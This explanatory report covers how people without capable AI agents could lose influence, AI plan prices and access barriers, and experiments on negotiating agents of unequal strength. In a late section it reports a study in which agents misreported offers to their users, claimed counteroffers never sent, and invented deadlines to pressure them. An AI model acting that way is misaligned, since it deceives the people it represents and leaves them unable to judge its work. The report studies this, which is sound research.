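# How people without capable AI could lose influence

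## What does it mean to lose influence when no one seizes power?

Most people have some say over their own lives and their society partly because others need something from them. Employers need their work, governments need their taxes and politicians need their votes. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that position. Many AI systems now work as agents, which pursue a goal for someone over many steps and act as well as advise. An agent can negotiate a contract, contest a bill or run a sales campaign. Some people and organisations have many excellent agents, while others have one mediocre agent or none. Those with weak agents or none may end up with lower wages, higher prices, worse public services and less political influence, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks and nobody attempts a coup.

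Researchers discuss this as gradual disempowerment and agentic inequality. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without a coordinated seizure of power. Agentic inequality means differences in power and outcomes caused by unequal availability, quality and quantity of AI agents. Writing on gradual disempowerment mostly concerns humanity as a whole, while writing on agentic inequality compares people with one another. Both concern relative influence, which is a person's or group's share of the power to affect outcomes. That share can shrink even as the person or group grows richer and more comfortable.

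### Whom an AI system works for

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system follows. A non-principal is anyone the system affects who cannot instruct it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, uses similar terms. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order. When Claude bargains for someone, the person on the other side is a non-principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that person but should not represent their interests, so a tenant who negotiates with a landlord's Claude agent still has nobody arguing for a lower rent.

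An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. This definition, which goes back to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), concerns only the system's motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its principal likes them is still aligned. Two people can therefore each have a perfectly aligned agent, and one of them can still lose every negotiation because the other's agent bargains better. Alignment also does not protect people other than the principal. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on how to develop AI that does not lie, gives the example of a system aligned with a principal who wants to deceive others.

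Loyalty is a separate matter, because an AI may answer to someone other than the person using it. A loyal AI serves its user's interests when they conflict with those of its provider or third parties. The idea comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who exercise judgment on someone else's behalf. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes loyalty as a duty to act in the beneficiary's interests and not to subordinate them to one's own or a third party's. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from breaches this duty even if the venture does well. Lange assigns the duty to the company that controls the software, not to the software itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent whose secret instructions favour certain sellers even when a lower price is available. This agent fully obeys the platform but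 is not loyal to the shopper. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI.

Suppose that every AI system obeys its principal and that nobody uses AI to take over. The first assumption is generous. Askell and colleagues concede that AI training is far from perfect and that a given model could turn out to have harmful values. They also do not aim for full obedience, since Claude may refuse a request it considers wrong, even one from Anthropic. The second assumption rules out one possible form of disempowerment that Bales describes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, in which a group of humans seizes power from everyone else with the help of AI systems. If people still lose influence under both assumptions, then better-behaved AI and better protection against coups will not be enough to prevent it.

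### Why institutions serve people

The argument that people could lose influence without anyone seizing power comes largely from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). It is based on an explanation of why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people. A firm has to offer terms that people will accept, and a government funded by taxes on labour has to keep its workers productive and reasonably willing to comply.

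AI weakens the dependence. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a later version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describes the consequences. Once machines outcompete people at labour, decision-making, art and companionship, decision-makers come under pressure to involve fewer people, and rivals displace those who resist. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, much like a state funded by oil. Explicit control weakens too, because companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money to influence law and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and grow richer still.

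David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in a January 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the most effective way to achieve growth.

On jobs, economists reply that under the principle of comparative advantage there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring, even if a machine does everything better. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the hassle of hiring people would outweigh the gain, just as employers do not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. He is more reassured by the idea that people's own aligned AI systems would warn them in time, which he calls the biggest reason for hope. This might still fail, because people can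 see a disaster coming and be unable to coordinate against it, as with the world wars. Those in power may also not let everyone have a fully aligned system. The government's AI would then do whatever the government wants, while everyone else would have what Duvenaud calls "hobbled civilian versions".

The historical claim is plausible but hard to test. Pensioners are a difficult case for it, since most no longer work and democratic governments still court their votes. But working taxpayers still finance those governments, and nobody has yet seen how a democracy treats its citizens when hardly any of them work. A weak point of the forecast is that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of those scenarios, observes.

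Critics also dispute whether the process would disempower everyone or only most people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, argues that the most convincing versions of the process either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. If all AI is obedient, only the second kind remains, in which some people lose influence to others. This may also happen before people lose influence to autonomous AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents.

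### Losing share while gaining income

A measure of humanity's overall influence would miss this kind of loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong effective influence, and acknowledges that the score leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A middling score could describe a society in which everyone has a moderate say, or one in which a minority decides nearly everything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to a particular person or group, so one group can have it while another has lost it in the same situation.

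Income illustrates the difference between relative and absolute loss. A person who earns $50,000 in an economy with a total income of $50 million has a share of one in a thousand. If AI then raises the total to $1 billion and the person's income doubles to $100,000, their share falls to one in ten thousand. They are still better off in absolute terms, because they can buy twice as much as before if prices stay the same.

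But some things do not multiply when an economy grows. Suppose a house in the city centre used to cost $250,000, or five years of this person's income, and its price keeps pace with total income because there is no room to build more. It now costs $5 million, or fifty years of their income. The same applies to anything people win by outspending one another. If each person's weight in a policy fight is proportional to what they spend on it, and everybody spends 1 per cent of their income, this person now spends twice as much as before but has a tenth of their former weight. Votes are an exception, since a person's vote counts the same however rich others become, although campaigning for votes costs money.

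A purely relative loss of influence is not necessarily bad, but it could lead to an absolute loss. European aristocrats lost much of their share of power as industry grew, yet they did not necessarily live worse for it, and many other people lived better. Someone might reasonably accept a tenth of their former share in exchange for twice the income. However, the ICML version of *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms. People with too little influence to defend their claim on land or energy could lose those as well.

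### What makes one person's agents better than another's

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) divides the advantage that agents give people into availability, quality and quantity. Availability fails when a person has no agent to use, because nobody sells one where they live, the law forbids it or the necessary infrastructure is missing. It also fails when an agent exists but the person can't use it, because it costs too much, works badly in their language or requires skills they lack. Someone with access to a language model may still lack an agent, since a model needs other software around it before it can carry out a task.

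An agent's quality covers its intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use tools, and disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Intelligence limits which tasks an agent can manage, and tool use determines whether it can do more than give advice. Even if falling prices give almost everyone an intelligent model, banks and software platforms may still decide whose agents can connect to their systems. The best disposition depends on the task, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.

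Quantity matters because someone with many agents can try many approaches to a problem at once. Several modest agents sometimes outperform a more advanced one, particularly if they run on different models or have different tools. But near-identical agents soon duplicate one another's work, and the returns from adding more can fall sharply. Sharp and colleagues considered dependence as a fourth dimension but decided to treat it as something that magnifies the other three. People with fewer alternatives will probably rely more on their agents and suffer more when the service degrades or stops.

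Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why agents pose a new problem, even though the rich have always had better tools. First, running many agents in parallel is closer to directing a workforce than to using a better tool, because the owner doesn't have to sit and operate them. Second, agents compete with each other directly. They negotiate, bid and plan for their users, so contests that used to depend on how people behaved may be decided by whose agents are stronger, at a speed no person can follow.

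Neither feature is wholly new. Large employers have always delegated at scale, and trading programs have bid against one another for decades. Their spread into everyday negotiations over rent, wages and medical bills would be new. Sharp and colleagues stress that the effect there could also be the opposite, because a cheap agent can do work that once required an expensive expert. They describe much of the relevant technology as new and largely unmeasured, though experiments have begun to show how much worse people do when a weaker agent negotiates for them.

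### Five ways to be without capable AI

When a landlord's agent writes to a tenant to renegotiate the rent, the tenant may be at a disadvantage for quite different reasons. Giving the tenant first-rate AI would fix only some of them.

| Situation | The tenant's position | Would a free, first-rate agent help? |
|---|---|---|
| No access | No agent works in the tenant's language, or the tenant cannot afford one | Yes |
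| A weaker system | The tenant's agent overlooks a clause that the landlord's agent slipped in | Yes, until the landlord buys something better |
| A system loyal to someone else | The tenant's agent comes from a letting platform that earns more when rents rise | Only if it answers to the tenant |
| A choice not to delegate | The tenant could use an agent and prefers to write the letters personally | No |
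| Inability to direct any AI | The tenant has advanced dementia and cannot say what they want | Only if someone else can instruct it properly |

Most discussion of unequal access concerns the top two rows. More capability does not fix the problem in the third row, and could make it worse. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*) distinguish agents that serve the platform company behind them from "agent advocates", which serve only the user. They expect platform agents to prevail by default, because platform companies already have the users and the data. They also warn that a platform agent would know its user as well as a close friend does, and that a company with its own interests could use that knowledge to manipulate the user. By that reasoning, a tenant might do better with a less capable advocate than with a more capable agent from the letting platform.

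People may have ethical or practical reasons for choosing not to delegate, and Sharp and colleagues do not count every such case as a barrier. The choice is less free the more it disadvantages the people who make it. If public offices begin to design their procedures around agents, a citizen who prefers to fill in the forms by hand will spend more time and make more mistakes.

Christiano remarks that if an assistant is too limited to recognise or communicate with a person, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the assistant is aligned with that person. A similar problem arises when the person is the one who cannot communicate. Infants, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born give no instructions that an AI could try to follow, so they are not principals of any AI system, even one set up for their benefit.

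## Who has capable AI, and what keeps others from it?

In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can now use a competent AI chatbot for free. The strongest models, and agents that can work on a task for hours, mostly require a subscription of $20 to $500 a month. Companies also keep a few models off the market. Price probably isn't what stops most people in rich countries from using capable AI, though it is the most visible barrier.

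### What the subscriptions include

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models that the public can use, and all three sell access in tiers. The details below are for November and December 2026 and come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Google's *Get more out of Gemini* and Anthropic's comparison of Claude plans.

| Plan | US price per month | Models in the chat app | Usage |
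|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | $0 and $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited text chats, with limits on files, images and voice |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol or the newer GPT-6.2, at medium and high thinking levels | Limits vary by model |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Adds the extra-high thinking level and GPT-6 Pro | Higher limits, rising with price |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet and Haiku | Limited |
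| Claude Pro | $20 | Adds Opus, and Fable for an extra charge per use | The baseline for dearer plans |
| Claude Max | $100 | Includes Fable for up to half the weekly limit | 5 times Claude Pro |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | As Max | 10 times Claude Pro per week |
| Gemini Free | $0 | Flash-Lite | The baseline for dearer plans |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Adds Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 times Free |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Adds Gemini 4 Argon | 4 times Free |
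| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Adds Gemini 4 Carbon | 20 or 80 times Free |

Claude Pro is also available for $200 a year, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*. The price of Ultra is from *Claude Pricing*, an independent guide by AI Toolbox.

Free ChatGPT users get Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). In August, OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats and a Think button, which makes Luna reason for longer but does not switch them to a larger model. OpenAI's strongest models, the Astra line, are available in ordinary chat only on Pro and business plans, though Plus subscribers can use them in Work and Codex, the company's agent products. Anthropic's strongest public line is Fable. Free users cannot select it, and Claude Pro subscribers pay for it by use on top of their $20 subscription, according to Anthropic's *Claude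 Fable models on your plan*.

The difference between free and paid plans matters more for agents than for conversation. Free Claude users can chat, search the web and create files, but they cannot hand off or schedule tasks, let Claude operate their browser, or use the coding agent Claude Code. Google includes automatic browsing only in plans costing $19.99 or more. OpenAI does let free users run its coding agent, Codex, on a mid-sized model, GPT-5.6 Terra. On the whole, though, free users can get advice from AI but have to pay about $20 for it to do some of the work as well.

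### Who pays

Few American consumers pay for AI. In the largest study of the question so far, *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) searched the credit and debit card records of 174 million consumers for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok. The records covered 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of the consumers paid at least one of the four companies; 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic. Nearly all who paid were on plans that cost $30 a month or less, so hardly any consumers had bought the $100 and $200 plans.

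An earlier news report, *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026), gave almost the same figure, with 3 per cent of US households paying for AI for personal use. The proportion is somewhat higher among ChatGPT users worldwide, at roughly one in eighteen. OpenAI counts more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*.

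Income affects who pays for AI, but less than might be expected. Egan and colleagues found that people who earn more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earn less than $50,000. Age mattered about as much, with people under 55 being 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. The pattern implies that the lowest earners pay at or below the average rate, and if so, fewer than one in twenty of the highest earners were paying. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, about 0.1% of a $200,000 income. High earners who don't subscribe are presumably content with free AI, have no use for more, or get it through work.

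The study leaves out free use and any AI that employers buy. If well-paid office workers are more likely to have a good model at work, as seems plausible, then the true gap in access by income is wider than 1.7. The ratio also covers anyone who pays for AI, whatever the plan, so it doesn't measure how much better the AI of the rich is. A plan at $200 a month would take almost 5 per cent of a $50,000 income.

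Egan and colleagues also found evidence that competition limits what AI companies can charge. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 per cent of customers are still subscribed after a year, less than for many other kinds of subscription, and switching rises when a rival releases a major model. The researchers used these patterns to estimate a model of supply and demand in which consumers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as interchangeable. A company that raised its price much would lose its customers, so most of the benefit should go to users. This conclusion depends on the leading companies staying close in quality, because a provider whose model was far better than any other could charge a good deal more for it.

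In July 2026, Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its expensive subscription plans. It had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and sell it only by use, because it was worried about running short of computing capacity. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Subscribers on the $20 plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, they effectively lost access. Competition protected the most valuable customers when there was not enough computing power for everyone.

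### Why harder work costs more

The computing power used to run a trained model is called inference compute. Providers measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and charge business customers per million tokens. A short question uses few tokens. A hard one uses more because the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. An agent uses even more because it also reads documents, operates tools, looks at the results and corrects its mistakes, often going over the same material many times.

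The choice of model can change the cost a hundredfold. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, and 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Suppose an agent preparing a dispute over a building contract reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000. Without the discount for text the model has recently read, the job costs $30 with Astra and 30 cents with Luna. Using ten Astra agents to try different lines of argument costs $300.

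A cheaper model may still cost more per usable result. OpenAI recommends that businesses calculate the cost per successful task, including failed attempts and the time people spend on checking. Suppose that checking each draft takes an hour of work worth $40, and that Astra succeeds half the time and Luna one time in ten. A usable result then costs $140 on average with Astra and $403 with Luna. A person who can't afford the better model has to spend more of their own time checking drafts, and may not be able to tell a good draft from a bad one.

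Subscribers don't pay per token, but their plans still limit how much they can use. On the $20 Plus plan, OpenAI estimates that a user can send between 5 and 45 messages to Astra in five hours, or between 350 and 3,000 to Luna. Large inputs, tasks with many steps and higher reasoning levels use up the allowance faster, though a higher reasoning level doesn't always produce a better result. A very fast version of Astra comes with the $500 plan and some large organisations' contracts, where it uses the allowance at eight times the normal rate. Subscribers to cheaper plans cannot get it by buying extra credits. A slower answer is just as good for most purposes, but speed could matter in an auction, or in a negotiation where the first acceptable offer wins.

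Staff at AI companies show how much AI one person can use when someone else is paying. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, at list prices. That is the price of a full year of the $200-a-month subscription, and over 230 working days it would come to about $550,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 in a day. Use has grown fast, from a median of a little over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI. He also reported that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of a human researcher.

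These sums overstate the gap in one way, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and a subscription may well include more use than the same money would buy by the token. AI researchers also aren't typical of the people a tenant or an employee has to deal with. A landlord has no use for $2,400 of AI a day, though a large insurer that handles thousands of disputes might. Still, the figure is evidence that, for at least some kinds of work, it is useful to spend more on AI than a consumer plan costs.

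### Models that money cannot buy

Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 because it could hack software, and gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. Axios later described Mythos as more powerful than Fable and still limited to a few trusted organisations. The restriction is sensible because defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers can find them with the same tool. But it also means that some organisations have a better model than anyone else can get at any price, and a small clinic or a tenants' association is unlikely to be among them.

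Most restrictions on who can use a new model at launch have been short. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began as a preview for trusted partners before its general release. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026). A head start of a few days hardly changes anyone's position in a rent negotiation or a job search, but one of many months might.

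Employees of AI companies always work with new models before customers do, and the leading companies have stronger models than any they have released. Mink points out that this gives the companies time to develop new ways of working, which their large inference budgets let them use at scale. He adds that the size of the advantage is hard to measure.

People can also lose permission to use a model after they have come to rely on it. Axios reports that in June 2026 Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks under US export controls. Many employees can use only the models that the administrator of their company's account allows. On Anthropic's enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 is off at launch until an administrator enables it. A week later, it becomes available to staff who already had an earlier Fable model, unless the administrator opts out.

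### Skill and place

Nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to Axios, but most often to look up basic information, as they did with search engines. Many could do more with the system they already have. They may not know that it can compare two insurance contracts or draft an appeal against a refused claim, and nobody has shown them how to check the result. Axios calls such people the "know-nots" and notes that experienced users have spent hundreds of hours on trial and error with systems that change every few weeks.

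Even people with expertise and a generous budget are not all confident users of AI. Fortune (2026), describing research at OpenAI, reports that a few users seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An agent working on a lease for several hours would presumably also need someone to notice when it goes wrong. Making AI cheaper does not provide that supervision, though a better model may need less of it.

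Where people live affects which AI products they can buy and how much of their income those products take. Google sells its $4.99 plan in more than 160 countries and territories and its more expensive plans in more than 150. But in June 2026 it still limited several agent features to the United States, including automatic browsing in Chrome and a service that telephones local businesses to ask about prices and availability. A subscriber elsewhere could have the same model without those features. Anyone in a supported location can use the free version of Claude, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, but the company has no standing discounts on its individual plans. A $20 monthly subscription takes 8 per cent of the income of someone who earns $3,000 a year. OpenAI adjusts the price of its cheap Go plan in some markets, and in January 2026 it planned to show advertising on both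 Go and the free plan.

Axios compares access to AI with access to electricity in the United States in 1930, when nearly 90 per cent of urban homes had power and about 10 per cent of farms did. Private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered customers, and the gap closed only after years of federal loans. The comparison works better for people without a decent internet connection than for everyone else. Once people are connected, a chatbot costs about as much to provide on a farm as in a city, and companies already give a basic one away. They ration the computing power behind the better ones, so a public programme to subsidise access would have to pay for computing power every year.

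### Cheaper models and open weights

Falling prices are the strongest force in the other direction. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) assembled a large dataset of the cost of running AI benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, and found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the $30 job from the building dispute would cost $3 to $6 a year from now and 30 cents to $1.20 the year after. The research group Epoch AI likewise found a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the speed varied a lot between tasks. An index of token prices cited by ITPro fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September.

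Gundlach and colleagues note, however, that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using models that cost more to run. The price of AI as capable as last year's best falls quickly, but the price of using the current best doesn't. A person with a fixed budget therefore gets better AI over time but may not catch up with someone who buys the best.

How much a weaker model disadvantages someone depends on the task. To understand a hospital letter or fill in a tax form correctly, a person needs a model that is good enough for the task. Once such a model is free, the problem is largely solved, even if other people have better models. Free users of ChatGPT may already be in this position for many everyday questions. But in a dispute where the other side has its own AI agent, how good a person's model needs to be depends on that agent, and can change whenever the other side upgrades.

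Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, also narrow the gap. As of late 2026, the best of them are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year. Open-weight models also put pressure on closed companies. Willison suggests that Kimi 3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, may have been a lesser reason Anthropic kept Fable in its subscriptions.

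An open model almost completely removes the barrier of permission. No administrator can switch off a copy that someone runs at home, and an export order like the one that took Fable offline would not delete it. But installing a model and connecting it to email, a browser and other tools takes more skill than opening an app. The largest open models also do not fit on an ordinary home computer, so most people who want one have to rent it from a hosting company. This usually costs less than using a comparable closed model, but the user again has to accept a company's terms.

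## What does a weaker AI agent cost the person it represents?

When AI agents bargain in experiments, the person with the weaker agent usually gets a worse price. The difference has ranged from about 1 to 14 per cent of the price, depending on the models and on whether the buyer or the seller had the weaker one. Weaker agents also close fewer deals, and sometimes agree to terms that leave their user worse off than no deal. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the rest comes from one small market among colleagues.

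### How skill moves a price

Suppose a seller will accept $10 or more for a chair, a buyer will pay up to $30, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they have $20 of gain to divide. At $20, each gains $10, while at $26, the seller gains $16 and the buyer gains $4.

A good agent can push the price towards the other side's limit by opening with an ambitious offer, conceding slowly, and working out from the replies how far the other side will go. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models and found a strong correlation between an agent's opening offer and its user's payout. A good agent also keeps secrets, because a buyer's agent that mentions the buyer's $30 limit invites an offer of $29. A really poor agent may sell the chair for $8, or haggle until the talks collapse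 and both sides lose the $20.

Patience also affects the price. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational bargainers would divide a gain if they knew each other's limits, took turns making offers, and valued a deal less with each round of delay. If the buyer offers first, the buyer's share is (1 − s) / (1 − bs), where b and s are the fractions of a deal's value that the buyer and the seller keep after one round of delay. If both keep 90 per cent, the buyer gets 53 per cent of the gain and the chair sells for about $19.50. If the buyer is in a hurry and keeps only 40 per cent, the buyer's share falls to 16 per cent and the price rises to about $26.90.

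Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, note that how urgently a person needs a deal can differ from the patience written into their agent's instructions. In their simulations, patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how agents divided the gain. A tenant who needs a flat by Friday could, at no extra cost, tell an agent to bargain as if there were no rush. This might work less well in practice, since the researchers told each agent how patient the other was supposed to be.

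### A market among colleagues

The one experiment with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office $100 each to spend in a week-long classified market. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person's answers shaped their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's Slack without consulting anyone.

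Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the four differed. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and participants later brought in their goods and exchanged them.

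The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
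| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Opus had a significant effect on prices and on the number of deals, but not on the chance of selling a particular item or on satisfaction. The $2.50 difference in price was 12 or 13 per cent of the mean price of $20.05. It was about a fifth of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison for an average effect. Individual gaps could be much larger. The same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and for $38 with a Haiku agent.

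The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals. Users got their models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus agents found keener buyers, they would have got higher prices even without haggling any better, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could inflate the estimates. The reason for the higher prices hardly matters to the user, since a good agent should also find keener buyers.

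### Why the losers may not notice

Participants also rated how fair their deals were, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off.

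Someone who would have paid $30 for the chair and gets it for $24 sees a saving of $6, but doesn't know that a better agent would have got it for $18. Anthropic's participants were in a better position to notice this than ordinary customers, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets, while most people see only the deal they got.

Still, this evidence is weak. With only 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred their Opus results, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. Some participants may also have cared more about clearing out a cupboard than about two or three dollars. A tenant who overpays by $200 a month, by contrast, has more reason to ask the neighbours what they pay.

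People who rely on an agent's account of a negotiation may find it harder to notice a bad deal. Pan and colleagues had agents negotiate while a second model played the user, who could answer questions and approve the deal. In 14.3 per cent of games, the agent misbehaved towards its user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Others claimed to have sent counteroffers they had not sent, or invented a deadline to hurry the user. This misbehaviour did not correlate with payouts, so a false report did not usually mean a bad deal, but it left the user without reliable information to judge the deal.

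### Bigger purchases and newer models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining over 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and houses. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each product was tested at five buyer budgets, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its user's budget.

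Researchers measured the cost of a weak agent by having DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, represent both buyer and seller, then replacing it on one side with a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more. Sellers got 6.9 to 14.1 per cent less, and those represented by GPT-3.5 lost the most.

Two per cent is a bigger loss than it sounds because most of the retail price was never open to negotiation. The buyer got 6.1 per cent off when both sides had strong agents, but only about half that, 3.0 per cent, when represented by GPT-3.5. Sellers also lose a larger share of their gain than of the price, because their costs do not fall with the price. If the price of the chair drops by 14 per cent from $20, the seller's gain over the $10 minimum drops by 28 per cent.

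This difference between buyers and sellers is mildly reassuring for shoppers, but less so for people who sell their work or goods to large organisations. Walmart already uses negotiating agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. A small supplier that responded with a cheap agent would be in the position where Zhu and colleagues found the larger loss.

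Some of the losses came from mistakes. GPT-3.5 exceeded its user's budget in 6 per cent of cases and the smallest Qwen model in 12 per cent, compared with 3 per cent or less for the stronger models. Several buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then accepted a price above retail because the budget allowed it. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents bargained less hard when they had more money to spend. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest, so a rich user who tells an agent about all their money may do worse than a poorer user with the same agent.

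The models in that study are now old. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a supplier who did not. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and zero for flagship models. Today's cheap models may therefore avoid the worst mistakes.

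People with a weaker agent may still get a smaller share of the gain. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent. When the two models swapped roles, so that GPT-5-mini was selling, the buyer's share rose by roughly 17 percentage points. This implies that a weak seller lost about 14 points and a weak buyer fewer than 3, the same lopsided pattern as in the older study. In the chair sale, the weaker agent would cost the seller nearly $3 and the buyer about 50 cents.

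When agents came from different companies, capability was a poor predictor of which one would get the better deal. Qwen3-Max is a highly capable model, but it kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to other companies' flagships, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent. Project Deal could not have found this, because both of its models were Claude. Someone who switches to a more capable model from another company might get worse terms, and they could not tell this from an ordinary benchmark score.

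AI agents also seem to have room to improve at negotiating. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on contracts with several terms to settle, where a good negotiator can find trade-offs that benefit both sides. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.3, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and the best open-weight model scored 25.1, all far below the maximum. The agents nearly always reached an agreement, but often not a very good one. Newer models probably do better, but the gap in scores suggests that, at least until recently, someone relying on a free model they could run themselves would have lost considerable value.

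### The skill of instructing an agent

Two people with the same model can also get different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set for buying and one for selling. A seller without a deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer without one could pay a dealer $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, since their bonus depended on how much their two agents gained. They could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

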